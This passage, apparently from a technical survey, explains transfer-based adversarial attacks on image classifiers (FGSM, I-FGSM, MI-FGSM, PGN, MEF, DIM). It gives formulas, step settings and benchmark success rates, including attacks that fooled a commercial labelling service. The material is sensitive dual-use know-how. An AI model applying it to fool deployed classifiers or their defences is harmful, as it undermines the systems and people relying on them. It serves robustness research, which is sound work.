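# Transfer-based adversarial attacks: gradient, input-transformation and ensemble methods, on images and beyond

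## What a transfer attack is and how its success is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, the input is a photograph, the model is a neural network that assigns it one of a thousand labels, and the change is faint noise that a person would hardly notice. Anyone with a copy of the model can make an adversarial example easily by using the model's gradients to decide how to change each pixel. A transfer attack doesn't require a copy. The attacker builds the example on their own model, the surrogate, and gives it unchanged to the model they want to fool, the victim. The attack works to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes. Transferability is how often examples built on one model fool another.

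In a white-box attack, the attacker can see everything about the victim model, including its architecture, weights and gradients. All other attacks are black-box. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) divides these into transfer attacks, which need no outputs from the victim, and query-based attacks, in which the attacker sends the victim many slightly different inputs and uses the outputs to adjust the attack. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) further divides query-based attacks into score-based attacks, which need the victim's numerical outputs, and decision-based attacks, which need only its final label.

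The operator of an online model can make query-based attacks harder by counting queries, limiting their rate or returning less detailed answers. These measures do nothing against an attack that the attacker computes entirely on their own machine. Keeping the weights secret does not help much either, if some public model is similar enough to stand in. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they did not know. They sent no queries to build their substitute, whereas Papernot and colleagues had earlier trained one on labels obtained by querying the victim. They submitted 100 adversarial images built on VGG-16, a public network, and judged that the labels returned for 57% of them had nothing to do with the picture.

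They had aimed each of those images at a particular wrong label, and Clarifai.com returned something close to that label for only 2% of them. The two figures differ because an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only with the wrong answer the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and reported that such examples transfer between networks. They split the training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in half, trained a small network on each half, and built examples that the first network always got wrong. The second network misclassified 5.9% of them, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they scaled the perturbations up from a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.1,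 the figures rose to 43% and 2.7%. They suspected that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered densely among ordinary inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued instead that networks behave too much like linear functions, so many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. From this they derived a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and a first explanation of why examples transfer. Both groups had tested transfer only on small images. Liu and colleagues carried out the first large study on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, using five networks and 100 pictures. Between 61% and 95% of the untargeted examples they optimised on one network also fooled another, depending on the pair. At most 4% of targeted examples made a second network predict the chosen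 label.

### From the loss to FGSM and I-FGSM

Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its true label and $L(f(x), y)$ for the loss of a classifier $f$, a number that grows as the classifier gives the true label less probability. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, $-\log p(y \mid x)$. The attacker looks for the image with the highest loss among all images close to the original:

$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)$$

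The constraint under the maximum is the perturbation budget. The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single input value, so the attacker may change every colour value of every pixel at once, each by up to $\epsilon$ in either direction. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss for the chosen label.

In a transfer attack, $f$ is the surrogate. The formula does not include the victim, so solving the problem better for the surrogate does not guarantee a better attack on the victim.

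Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept $\epsilon$ at 16 or less in most of their experiments, on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, because people see such changes as slight noise if they see them at all. A limit of 16/255 is now common for transfer attacks on images. Liu and colleagues instead measured distortion by the root mean square change over all pixels, which averaged roughly 23 on the same scale for the single-surrogate examples behind the percentages above. If no pixel changes by more than 16, the root mean square change can't exceed 16 either. Their images were therefore more distorted than current tests allow, and their transfer rates are not directly comparable with newer ones.

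Finding the exact maximum for a deep network is not practical, so attackers approximate. Close to $x$, the loss after adding a perturbation $\eta$ is roughly $L(f(x), y) + \eta \cdot \nabla_x L$, where $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Each pixel value contributes its own product of change and gradient to that sum. The product is largest when the change has the same sign as the gradient and uses up the whole budget, which gives FGSM:

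$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right)$$

Computing the step takes one backward pass through the network and uses only the sign of the gradient. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, changing each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $n = 150{,}528$ values, so small changes to each can add up to a large change in the output. This is the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's classification of a photograph with an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record.

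FGSM has held up better than the linearity assumption used to explain it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in the same linear region of the network, as that explanation assumes. It found that they did not, and that the network was considerably more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

Kurakin and colleagues extended FGSM in the obvious way, by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each. They called this the basic iterative method; most later papers call it I-FGSM. With $x_0 = x$ and a step size $\alpha$,

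$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{ x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(f(x_t), y)\right) \right\}$$

The clip operation moves any value outside the budget or the valid pixel range back to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 per step for 20 steps, with a budget of 16. Wang and colleagues used 10 steps of 1.6, just enough to reach the edge of the budget.

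Four made-up pixel values show the difference between the two attacks, with $\epsilon = 16$ and $\alpha = 1.6$ on the 0 to 255 scale:

| Original value | Gradient of the loss | After FGSM | After one step of I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +0.020 | 136 | 121.6 |
| 200 | −0.001 | 184 | 198.4 |
| 250 | +0.030 | 255 | 251.6 |
| 3 | −0.010 | 0 | 1.4 |

The second value moves as far as the first, although its gradient is twenty times smaller. FGSM would move the third value to 266 and the fourth to −13, so clipping sets them to 255 and 0. Under the linear approximation, FGSM raises the loss by 16 × 0.020 + 16 × 0.001 + 5 × 0.030 + 3 × 0.010 = 0.516, and the single small step raises it by about 0.098.

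I-FGSM then computes a new gradient at the updated image. Suppose the gradient for the first pixel stays positive for six steps and turns negative for the remaining four. The pixel ends at 120 + 9.6 − 6.4 = 123.2, a change of 3.2 out of the allowed 16, whereas FGSM sets it to 136 using only one gradient. Because I-FGSM can correct earlier steps, it is better at fooling the model that supplies the gradients. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, Kurakin and colleagues found it stronger than FGSM at every budget below 48.

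The last column of the table includes the value 121.6, which an ordinary image file cannot store. Wang and colleagues note that several studies nevertheless evaluate such floating-point images, and recommend saving the examples as PNG or JPG files before testing them on the victim.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the victim misclassifies, but papers differ on which examples they count. Wang and colleagues count all adversarial examples. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) count only inputs that the victim classified correctly before the attack, to exclude errors it made without the attack. Liu and colleagues avoided such errors by choosing 100 images that all five of their models classified correctly.

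"Fooling rate" also has no settled definition. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the share of images whose predicted label changes, which can be measured without the true labels. *SAIPAS* (2025), which concerns attacks on radar target recognition, uses the term for the share of correctly classified inputs that become misclassified. Mamede and colleagues call this same measure the success rate.

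A small example shows how much these counts can differ. Before any attack, the victim classifies 80 of 100 images correctly. The attack turns 20 of those 80 correct answers into errors. The 20 images that were already misclassified stay misclassified, but 6 of them get a different wrong label.

- Over all 100 images, the victim is wrong on 40, a success rate of 40%.
- Over the 80 images it first got right, the rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%.
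- The label changed on 26 images, so the fooling rate in the sense of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues is 26%.

An attack that changed nothing would still score 20% on the first count and zero on the other two. In general, if the victim's error rate on clean images is $e$ and the attack turns a share $s$ of its correct answers into errors, the first count is $e + (1 - e)s$, provided that the original errors remain errors. This exceeds $s$ by $e(1 - s)$. The gap is largest for weak attacks on inaccurate victims, where readers most need to know whether anything transferred.

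*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) adds another measure, the transfer rate, which is the share of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the victim. If 50 of the 100 examples above fooled the surrogate, and 30 of those also fooled the victim, the transfer rate is 60%. An attack can therefore have a high transfer rate even if it often fails on its own surrogate.

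The choice of surrogate affects the measured success rate as much as the choice of denominator does. Mamede and colleagues trained 60 deepfake detectors, models that sort real face images from manipulated ones, and attacked each with examples built on each of the others. Averaged over surrogates, the success rate was 7.21% for one attack method and 19.52% for the other. The rate rose to 64.48% when they pooled both methods and used the example that worked best against the victim for each image. This pool excluded surrogates that shared the victim's network type or were trained on all of the victim's manipulated training images. An attacker who never sees the victim's output cannot know which example to pick, so 64.48% is an upper bound. Still, a defender who reads only the average could badly underestimate the risk.

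### The common test bed

Papers also vary in their images, models and budgets, so a published success rate is hard to interpret without its set-up. Wang and colleagues reran more than one hundred transfer attacks under shared conditions. They used 1,000 images in the format of ImageNet, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, and a budget of 16/255. They ran untargeted attacks for 10 steps and targeted attacks for 300. Their usual surrogate was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which scans the image with small learned filters.

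The benchmark includes eight undefended models and five defences. Four of the undefended models are convolutional networks (ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), and four are vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin), which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Among the defences, AT is a model trained on adversarial examples, and RS (randomised smoothing) relies on predictions under added random noise. HGD, NRP and DiffPure try to remove the perturbation from the image before classification.

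The "Average" column at the end of the tables includes the surrogate. For I-FGSM built on ResNet-50, the average over thirteen models is 27.7%, but this includes the 99.6% success rate on ResNet-50 itself, which is a white-box result and doesn't measure transfer. The mean over the seven other undefended models is 19.6%. In the comparison of ensemble attacks, which use several surrogates at once, up to four of the thirteen columns are surrogates, so they distort the average more.

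The column can also blur a comparison between attacks, as the two basic methods show:

| Model | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 49.2% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% |
| ViT | 11.9% | 7.5% |
| PiT | 14.1% | 11.7% |
| Visformer | 18.7% | 14.4% |
| Swin | 19.4% | 15.7% |
| Mean of the seven undefended victims | 28.5% | 19.6% |
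| "Average" column, with surrogate and defences | 30.3% | 27.7% |

By the "Average" column the two attacks are less than three points apart. On the seven undefended victims the gap is nearly nine points.

The results for the defences need a different caution. Wang and colleagues divide by all examples, so errors that a model would have made on clean images count as successes. The AT model misclassifies 40.0% of the examples under FGSM and 39.7% under I-FGSM, although the same two attacks differ by 18 points on VGG-16. Because the AT figures are so similar, they probably consist largely of images the model gets wrong anyway. The targeted results support this, since an existing error seldom matches the attacker's chosen label, and all but one of the targeted attacks in the benchmark score 0.3% or less against AT.

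I-FGSM optimises the perturbation more carefully than FGSM and has slightly more than twice its success on the surrogate, ResNet-50, but it does worse on all seven undefended victims. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which I-FGSM adapts the perturbation to peculiarities of ResNet-50 that other models lack. Adding momentum, an early remedy among gradient methods, raises the mean success rate over the same seven victims to 34.3%.

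## Gradient methods on images

I-FGSM fools its surrogate model almost every time, but in Wang and colleagues' benchmark it transfers worse than one-step FGSM to all seven undefended victim models. Gradient methods keep I-FGSM's surrogate, loss and perturbation budget, and change only how the attacker chooses each step's direction.

Most of these methods adapt techniques from neural network training. A transfer attack adjusts an image's pixels to fool the surrogate but is judged by how the image performs on new models, just as training adjusts a network's weights to fit the training data but is judged by how the network performs on new data. Seen this way, I-FGSM overfits to its surrogate much as a model can overfit to its training data. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes that many earlier attacks rest on this analogy.

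In the formulas below, $L(x)$ is the surrogate's loss on image $x$ with its true label, and $\nabla L(x)$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixel values.

### Momentum and look-ahead

MI-FGSM replaces the current gradient with momentum, a running sum of all gradients so far:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla L(x_t)}{\|\nabla L(x_t)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\right\}$$

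The L1 norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all components, so dividing each gradient by its L1 norm gives them all a norm of 1. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how quickly the weight of earlier gradients shrinks. The method reduces to I-FGSM when $\mu = 0$, and it weights all gradients so far equally at the usual setting of $\mu = 1$.

Take an "image" with only two values, a decay factor of 1, and three normalised gradients in a row:

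| Step | Normalised gradient | I-FGSM moves the values | Momentum | MI-FGSM moves the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | up, up | (0.6, 0.4) | up, up |
| 2 | (0.7, −0.3) | up, down | (1.3, 0.1) | up, up |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.4) | up, up | (1.9, 0.5) | up, up |

With steps of 1.6, the second value ends 1.6 above its start under I-FGSM and 4.8 above it under MI-FGSM. Two of the three gradients pointed up, and momentum kept the value rising despite the other. In a real attack the third gradients would differ, because the two attacks would have reached different images by then. If the opposing gradient reflects a quirk of the surrogate at one point, overriding it should help the example transfer.

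Without normalisation, one large gradient can dominate the momentum. Suppose the second gradient, before normalisation, was (7, −3), ten times larger than the others. Without the division, the momentum after step 2 would be (7.6, −2.6), and the second value would move down at both remaining steps. Large differences in gradient size are common with the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is tiny while the surrogate assigns the true label a probability close to 1 and grows as the attack takes effect.

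NI-FGSM adds a look-ahead, an idea from Nesterov's accelerated gradient method. Momentum will carry the image some way in a known direction whatever the next gradient is, so the attacker computes that gradient further along:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha \, \mu \, g_t$$

The attack then uses $\nabla L(\tilde{x}_t)$ in place of $\nabla L(x_t)$ in the momentum formula. If the formula is taken literally, the look-ahead is tiny. After nine steps, the absolute values of the components of $g_t$ add up to at most 9, so the look-ahead changes the 150,528 values of an image by less than 0.0001 each on average, on a scale of 0 to 255. Dividing each gradient by the mean of its absolute values, rather than their sum, would make the look-ahead as large as one or more real steps. This change would not affect MI-FGSM, which uses only the signs of $g_t$.

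In the benchmark, the look-ahead adds little to momentum: the mean success rate on the seven undefended victims rises from 34.3% to 37.6%.

### Averaging over nearby images

MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM compute one gradient per step. VMI-FGSM, or variance tuning, also computes gradients at $N$ random neighbours of the current image and records how their average differs from the gradient at the image itself:

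$$V(x_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla L(x_t + r_i) - \nabla L(x_t)$$

At the next step, the attacker adds this correction to the new gradient before normalising it:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla L(x_t) + V(x_{t-1})}{\|\nabla L(x_t) + V(x_{t-1})\|_1}$$

Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is −0.3, but its average over the neighbours is +0.1. The correction is the difference, +0.4. VMI-FGSM adds this to the next gradient for that value, so a gradient of −0.2 becomes +0.2. In the settings that Ge and colleagues list, the attacker draws 20 neighbours, which differ from the current image by up to 24 in each pixel value. This is more than the finished example is allowed to differ from the original.

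Wang and colleagues write this formula with $V(x_t)$ in place of $V(x_{t-1})$. Taken literally, their version cancels the gradient at the current image and leaves only the average over the neighbours. This simpler attack may work better. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) built examples on ResNet-50 and tested them on eight other models, three of them adversarially trained. The average success rate was 28.6% for MI-FGSM, 48.1% for VMI-FGSM, and 63.7% for momentum with a plain average of 20 neighbouring gradients. The neighbours in this last attack could differ from the current image by up to 32 per value, so the wider radius may account for some of its advantage over VMI-FGSM.

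EMI-FGSM also averages gradients, but takes them at points along the direction of the previous average gradient rather than at random points. With its usual 11 points per step, its average attack success rate on the benchmark's seven victim models is 58.3%, compared with 54.6% for VMI-FGSM.

MIG takes its extra points from much further away. It uses integrated gradients, a technique for explaining which parts of an input drive a network's output. For an output $F$ and a reference image $b$, the integrated gradient of pixel value $j$ is

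$$IG_j(x) = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(b + s(x - b)\right)}{\partial x_j}\, ds$$

The integral averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the image, and in practice a sum over a limited number of points replaces it. MIG accumulates these integrated gradients in its momentum, whereas MI-FGSM accumulates ordinary gradients. The reference is commonly a black image, which makes the points on the line darkened copies of the original image. SIM, an input transformation, also averages gradients over copies with scaled pixel values, and its benchmark results are within 1.2 points of MIG's on all seven victim models.

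MIG averages 48.4%, between NI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM. Its successor MuMoDIG, which draws paths from several reference images, averages 73.0%. Part of that gain probably comes from the input transformations that MuMoDIG also applies. In the benchmark, MuMoDIG trails PGN, one of the attacks described next, by 4.7 points on the vision transformer ViT. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) switched the transformations off, and MuMoDIG trailed PGN by 25.8 points on a similar transformer.

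### Moving towards flat regions

Another group of methods is based on the shape of the loss surface, meaning the surrogate's loss as a function of the input image. If the victim's loss surface resembles the surrogate's but is slightly displaced, an example on a sharp peak of the surrogate's surface may have a much lower loss on the victim, while an example on a broad plateau would still have a high loss. Whether flatness itself causes transfer is disputed. *Transferability Bound Theory* (2023) derives a bound on transferability that flatness alone does not determine.

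Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) turns the idea into a worst-case problem:

$$\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \epsilon_n} L(x' + n)$$

The attacker first looks for the nearby perturbation $n$ that lowers the loss most, usually with ten small descent steps. They then change the image to raise the loss at that low point. If even the lowest loss nearby is high, the image lies on a high plateau. In the settings that Ge and colleagues list, $\epsilon_n$ is 16/255, the attack runs for 400 steps, and the search for $n$ begins only after the first 100.

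Ge and colleagues' own attack, PGN (penalising gradient norm), measures flatness by the size of the gradient, since a small gradient means that small moves barely change the loss. At a random neighbour $x'$ of the current image, PGN maximises

$$L(x') - \lambda \, \|\nabla L(x')\|_2$$

Differentiating the penalty brings in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which is far too large to compute for an image. PGN gets around this by comparing two gradients. Write $g'$ for the gradient at $x'$, and $g^*$ for the gradient at a second point $x^*$, a short distance $\alpha$ downhill from $x'$. The change from $g'$ to $g^*$, divided by $\alpha$, approximates the product of the Hessian and the downhill direction. This gives

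$$g' + \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}(g^* - g') = (1 - \delta)\, g' + \delta\, g^*, \qquad \delta = \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}$$

The usual setting is $\delta = 0.5$, which makes the penalised gradient the average of two ordinary gradients. Suppose two pixel values both have a gradient of 0.4 at $x'$. At $x^*$, the first still has 0.4, but the second has −0.6. Their averages are 0.4 and −0.1, so averaging weakens or even reverses a gradient that changes quickly over a short distance. PGN repeats this for 20 random neighbours per step, each pixel value differing by up to 48, and uses the overall average to update the momentum. The published algorithm divides $g'$ by its L1 norm to find $x^*$, so, as with NI-FGSM's look-ahead, $x'$ and $x^*$ almost coincide if the formula is taken literally.

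Ge and colleagues tested the penalty by adding it to I-FGSM and MI-FGSM with a single random neighbour per step, which raised average success on seven victim models by 5.3 and 7.2 points respectively. Averaging over many neighbours seems to help more than the penalty. In the test by Niu and colleagues, PGN reached 73.8% success on the eight victim models, about 45 points above MI-FGSM. Plain averaging over neighbours gained 35 of those points with half as many gradients.

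MEF (maximin expected flatness) has the highest success rate of any gradient method in the benchmark. Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, first presented it under the name NCS. Their objective rewards a neighbourhood where the loss is high on average and varies little:

$$\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \min_{\|x'_i - x_i\|_\infty \le \gamma} \; E(L) - \lambda\, \sigma(L)$$

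The $x_i$ are 20 random neighbours of the current image, each differing from it by at most 32 per value. The inner minimum shifts each neighbour by at most $\gamma = 2.4$ per value, to a point $x'_i$ where the objective is lower. $E(L)$ and $\sigma(L)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the loss over these shifted points. Qiu and colleagues argue that without this shift, the losses at the sampled points become nearly equal as the attack proceeds, so sampling them gives little information.

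Solving the inner problem properly would cost extra gradients, so MEF reuses old ones. The simplest version moves each neighbour against the gradient computed for its predecessor at the previous step. The version in the experiments instead uses the two previous gradients:

$$x'_i = x_i - \gamma \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\tilde{g}_{t-2,i} - \tilde{g}_{t-1,i}\right)$$

Qiu and colleagues report that this transfers better, but it only loosely matches the minimum in the objective. At the second step, the older gradient is still zero, so the formula moves the neighbours in the direction that previously raised the loss. The standard deviation also has little direct influence, because $\lambda$ is only about 0.0006 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Most of MEF's advantage must therefore come from where it samples.

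Qiu and colleagues also relate their attack mathematically to RAP and PGN. Their objective becomes RAP's when it uses a single neighbour and a shift as wide as the whole neighbourhood. With no shift and a small neighbourhood, the standard deviation is roughly proportional to the size of the gradient, which gives PGN's penalty.

### Results on the same victims

These are the benchmark's success rates, in percent, for examples built on ResNet-50:

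| Attack | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 33.6 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 15.7 | 19.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 53.4 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 28.1 | 34.3 |
| NI-FGSM | 66.5 | 59.3 | 38.9 | 15.4 | 23.4 | 30.1 | 29.7 | 37.6 |
| MIG | 69.0 | 63.7 | 52.1 | 24.8 | 36.5 | 48.4 | 44.3 | 48.4 |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8 | 66.9 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 47.0 | 54.5 | 53.5 | 54.6 |
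| RAP | 87.8 | 85.9 | 63.0 | 23.8 | 40.8 | 54.1 | 53.7 | 58.4 |
| PGN | 88.7 | 86.3 | 85.5 | 50.1 | 68.7 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 75.7 |
| MEF | 95.3 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 80.8 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 86.7 |

Success on the surrogate does not predict this ranking. All eight attacks fool ResNet-50 at least 98.7% of the time, and PGN, the second best at transfer, has the lowest success rate on the surrogate.

Every attack transfers better to the three convolutional victims, which share ResNet-50's basic design, than to the four vision transformers. MI-FGSM averages 49.6% on the convolutional victims and 22.8% on the transformers. MEF narrows the gap, averaging 93.6% and 81.6%. RAP has the widest gap, averaging 78.9% and 43.1%. It beats VMI-FGSM by 14 points on the convolutional victims but loses to it by almost 4 on the transformers, a difference that is not visible in the overall means. Averaging over random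 neighbours appears to help more than RAP's worst-case search when the victim's design differs from the surrogate's.

MEF's gain over I-FGSM varies widely by defence. Against HGD, the success rate rises from 5.9% with I-FGSM to 86.7% with MEF. Against DiffPure, which also tries to remove the perturbation, it rises only from 8.7% to 44.3%, and against the adversarially trained model AT it rises by just 7.9 points.

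Newer methods are often no better than older ones. Of the 21 gradient methods that Wang and colleagues list after VMI-FGSM, ten have a lower mean than VMI-FGSM on the seven undefended victims: MIG, I-FGS²M, AI-FGTM, VA-I-FGSM, PC-I-FGSM, IE-FGSM, GNP, DTA, GI-FGSM and AdaMSI-FGM. Three of these also have a lower mean than plain MI-FGSM: I-FGS²M (25.0%), VA-I-FGSM (25.9%) and AI-FGTM (31.5%). Wang and colleagues name AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM as examples of methods that earlier studies had not compared fairly.

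The benchmark runs all these attacks on the same images, with the same perturbation budget and number of steps, but some attacks need more computation per step. IE-FGSM, for example, averages the gradients at two points per step and reaches 42.1%, while VMI-FGSM in its usual setting computes about 20 gradients per step and reaches 54.6%. A method that scores lower than VMI-FGSM can therefore still be a good choice for an attacker with little computing power.

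Qiu and colleagues counted the gradients that each attack computes per image:

| Attack | Gradients per step | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM | 1 | 10 |
| EMI-FGSM | 11 | 110 |
| VMI-FGSM | 20 | 200 |
| MEF (as NCS) | 20 | 200 |
| PGN | 40 | 400 |
| RAP | about 10, once the inner search begins | 2,500 |

All the attacks except RAP run for 10 steps. RAP's total is for its original settings, and it rose to 3,100 when Qiu and colleagues lengthened the attack to improve its results. By the formula above, VMI-FGSM also needs the gradient at the current image, which makes 21 gradients per step.

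Computing more gradients helps a good deal at first, as the improvement from MI-FGSM to VMI-FGSM shows, but it does not explain how the top methods rank. MEF's mean is 32 points higher than VMI-FGSM's with about the same number of gradients, and MEF beats PGN while using half as many.

### Attacks from late 2025 and 2026

Several newer attacks refine the sampling or the measure of flatness. The benchmark includes none of them, so their rank depends on the comparisons in their own papers.

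Gradient-guided sampling (GGS), by Niu and colleagues, keeps the plain average of 20 gradients per step but draws the neighbours one after another:

$$\hat{x}_i = x_t + |r_i| \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla L(\hat{x}_{i-1})\right)$$

The distance $|r_i|$ is random for each pixel value, up to 32, but the direction follows the gradient at the previous neighbour. On the eight victims in their test, this raised the success rate from 63.7% with random directions to 79.9%, six points above PGN with half the computation. Taking the direction from the sum of all earlier gradients instead lowered the rate to 58.8%. They suggest that summing lets poor early samples constrain all the later ones.

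GGS samples where the loss should be higher, whereas RAP looks for the lowest loss nearby. Both transfer better than MI-FGSM, so RAP's worst-case argument cannot fully explain why nearby gradients help. GGS is still weak at targeted attacks. Niu and colleagues report an average targeted success rate of 17.7% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but this includes 90.7% on ResNet-50 itself. Over the eight victim models, GGS averages 8.5%, compared with 1.5% for PGN.

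The adversarial flatness attack (AFA) of Zhang and colleagues addresses what they call deceptive flatness, in which an image lies on a small flat patch surrounded by steep slopes. They combine RAP's measure of flatness, the change in loss to the worst neighbour, with PGN's, the largest gradient nearby. Approximating both takes four gradients, $g_0$ to $g_3$, for each of 20 sampled points, or 80 per step. The direction they derived worked poorly on its own, so they added the gradients at the three extra points:

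$$g_0 + \lambda_f\left[\beta_f (g_1 - g_0) + (1 - \beta_f)(g_3 - g_2)\right] + g_1 + g_2 + g_3$$

In AFA's settings, $\lambda_f$ is about 0.003, so the bracketed term has almost no effect and AFA in practice sums four gradients. PGN with $\delta = 0.5$ similarly averages two. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, AFA beats PGN by 4.3 points on Inception-v3 and by 1.0 on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, but uses twice the computation.

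Zhang and colleagues also tested NCS, the first version of MEF, and mostly found it weaker than PGN, the reverse of what Qiu and colleagues had reported. For examples built on Inception-v3 and tested on Inception-v4, the two groups' results for PGN are nearly identical, at 90.5% and 90.6%. For NCS, Zhang and colleagues measured 82.5% and Qiu and colleagues 91.2%, although both papers list the same main settings. The difference probably comes from how one group implemented NCS. The benchmark's results support Qiu and colleagues, and Xiaosen Wang and Zhijin Ge, who co-wrote both the benchmark and PGN papers, had no obvious reason to favour MEF.

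The remaining attacks change where or how they measure flatness. Peng, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack*, pick PGN's second point differently. They subtract a running average of past gradients from the current gradient and step against the remainder, to avoid the steepest spot nearby. The gain is small. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, their attack averages 84.6% and PGN 84.2%, and both averages include the surrogate itself. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) points out that RAP and PGN ignore the curvature of the loss surface, and builds an objective from the Hessian. Tao, Peng and Wang (2026), in *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack*, measure flatness along the whole path from the current image to a nearby minimum of the loss and penalise low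 points on the way. They report better results than earlier attacks in all their experiments.

GGS and MEF can be compared indirectly, because the benchmark and Niu and colleagues' experiments both use examples built on ResNet-50 and tested on Inception-v3, ViT and PiT. Their figures for PGN and VMI-FGSM agree to within one point on each of these victims. On Inception-v3, GGS reaches 89.6% and MEF 91.4%. The two are level on PiT, at 81.0% and 80.8%, but on ViT, the hardest victim in the benchmark, GGS reaches 60.2% and MEF 68.4%.

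## Input transformations on images

The strongest gradient methods average the surrogate's gradient over random images close to the current one. Input-transformation methods also take gradients at other images, but they make those images by resizing, shifting, darkening or rearranging the current one. Shifting an image by one pixel can change a value at the edge of an object by 200 on the 0 to 255 scale, far more than the random images differ from the current one. These changes can exceed the perturbation budget because it limits only the finished adversarial example.

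Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, write the usual form of these attacks. At each step, the attacker draws $N$ random transformations $T_1, \dots, T_N$ and averages the gradients over the transformed copies:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla_x L\left(f(T_j(x_t)), y\right)$$

The average gradient over the transformed copies replaces the single gradient in MI-FGSM. The attack computes each gradient with respect to the pixels of $x_t$, so the gradient passes back through the transformation. If a copy moves the image one pixel to the right, the gradient at pixel 11 of the copy counts towards pixel 10 of the original. The victim model receives only the untransformed example.

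A perturbation that works for only one exact arrangement of pixels probably exploits a quirk of the surrogate. If it also works on many altered copies of the image, it depends less on how the surrogate processes one particular input.

Every copy keeps the same label $y$, so the method assumes that the altered image still shows the same class and that the surrogate still classifies it correctly. If the alteration alone makes the surrogate misclassify the image, the loss is high even without an adversarial perturbation, and the gradient may have little to do with the features that identify the object.

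Liang and colleagues' attack, PIA, moves the corners of the image at random, as if the camera had changed position. Moving them too far lowers the success rate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average success rate on seven other models was 72.8% when each corner could move by up to 5% of the image's height and width, 80.5% at 30%, and 75.0% at 45%.

### Resizing and padding

DIM, the diverse inputs method, was the first attack in this family. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested a version that transforms the image with probability 0.5 at each step. The transformation resizes a 299 by 299 image to a random size of up to 329 by 329, then pads it with zeros to 330 by 330. DIM uses one copy per step, so $N = 1$ in the formula above, and only momentum combines the gradients of different copies.

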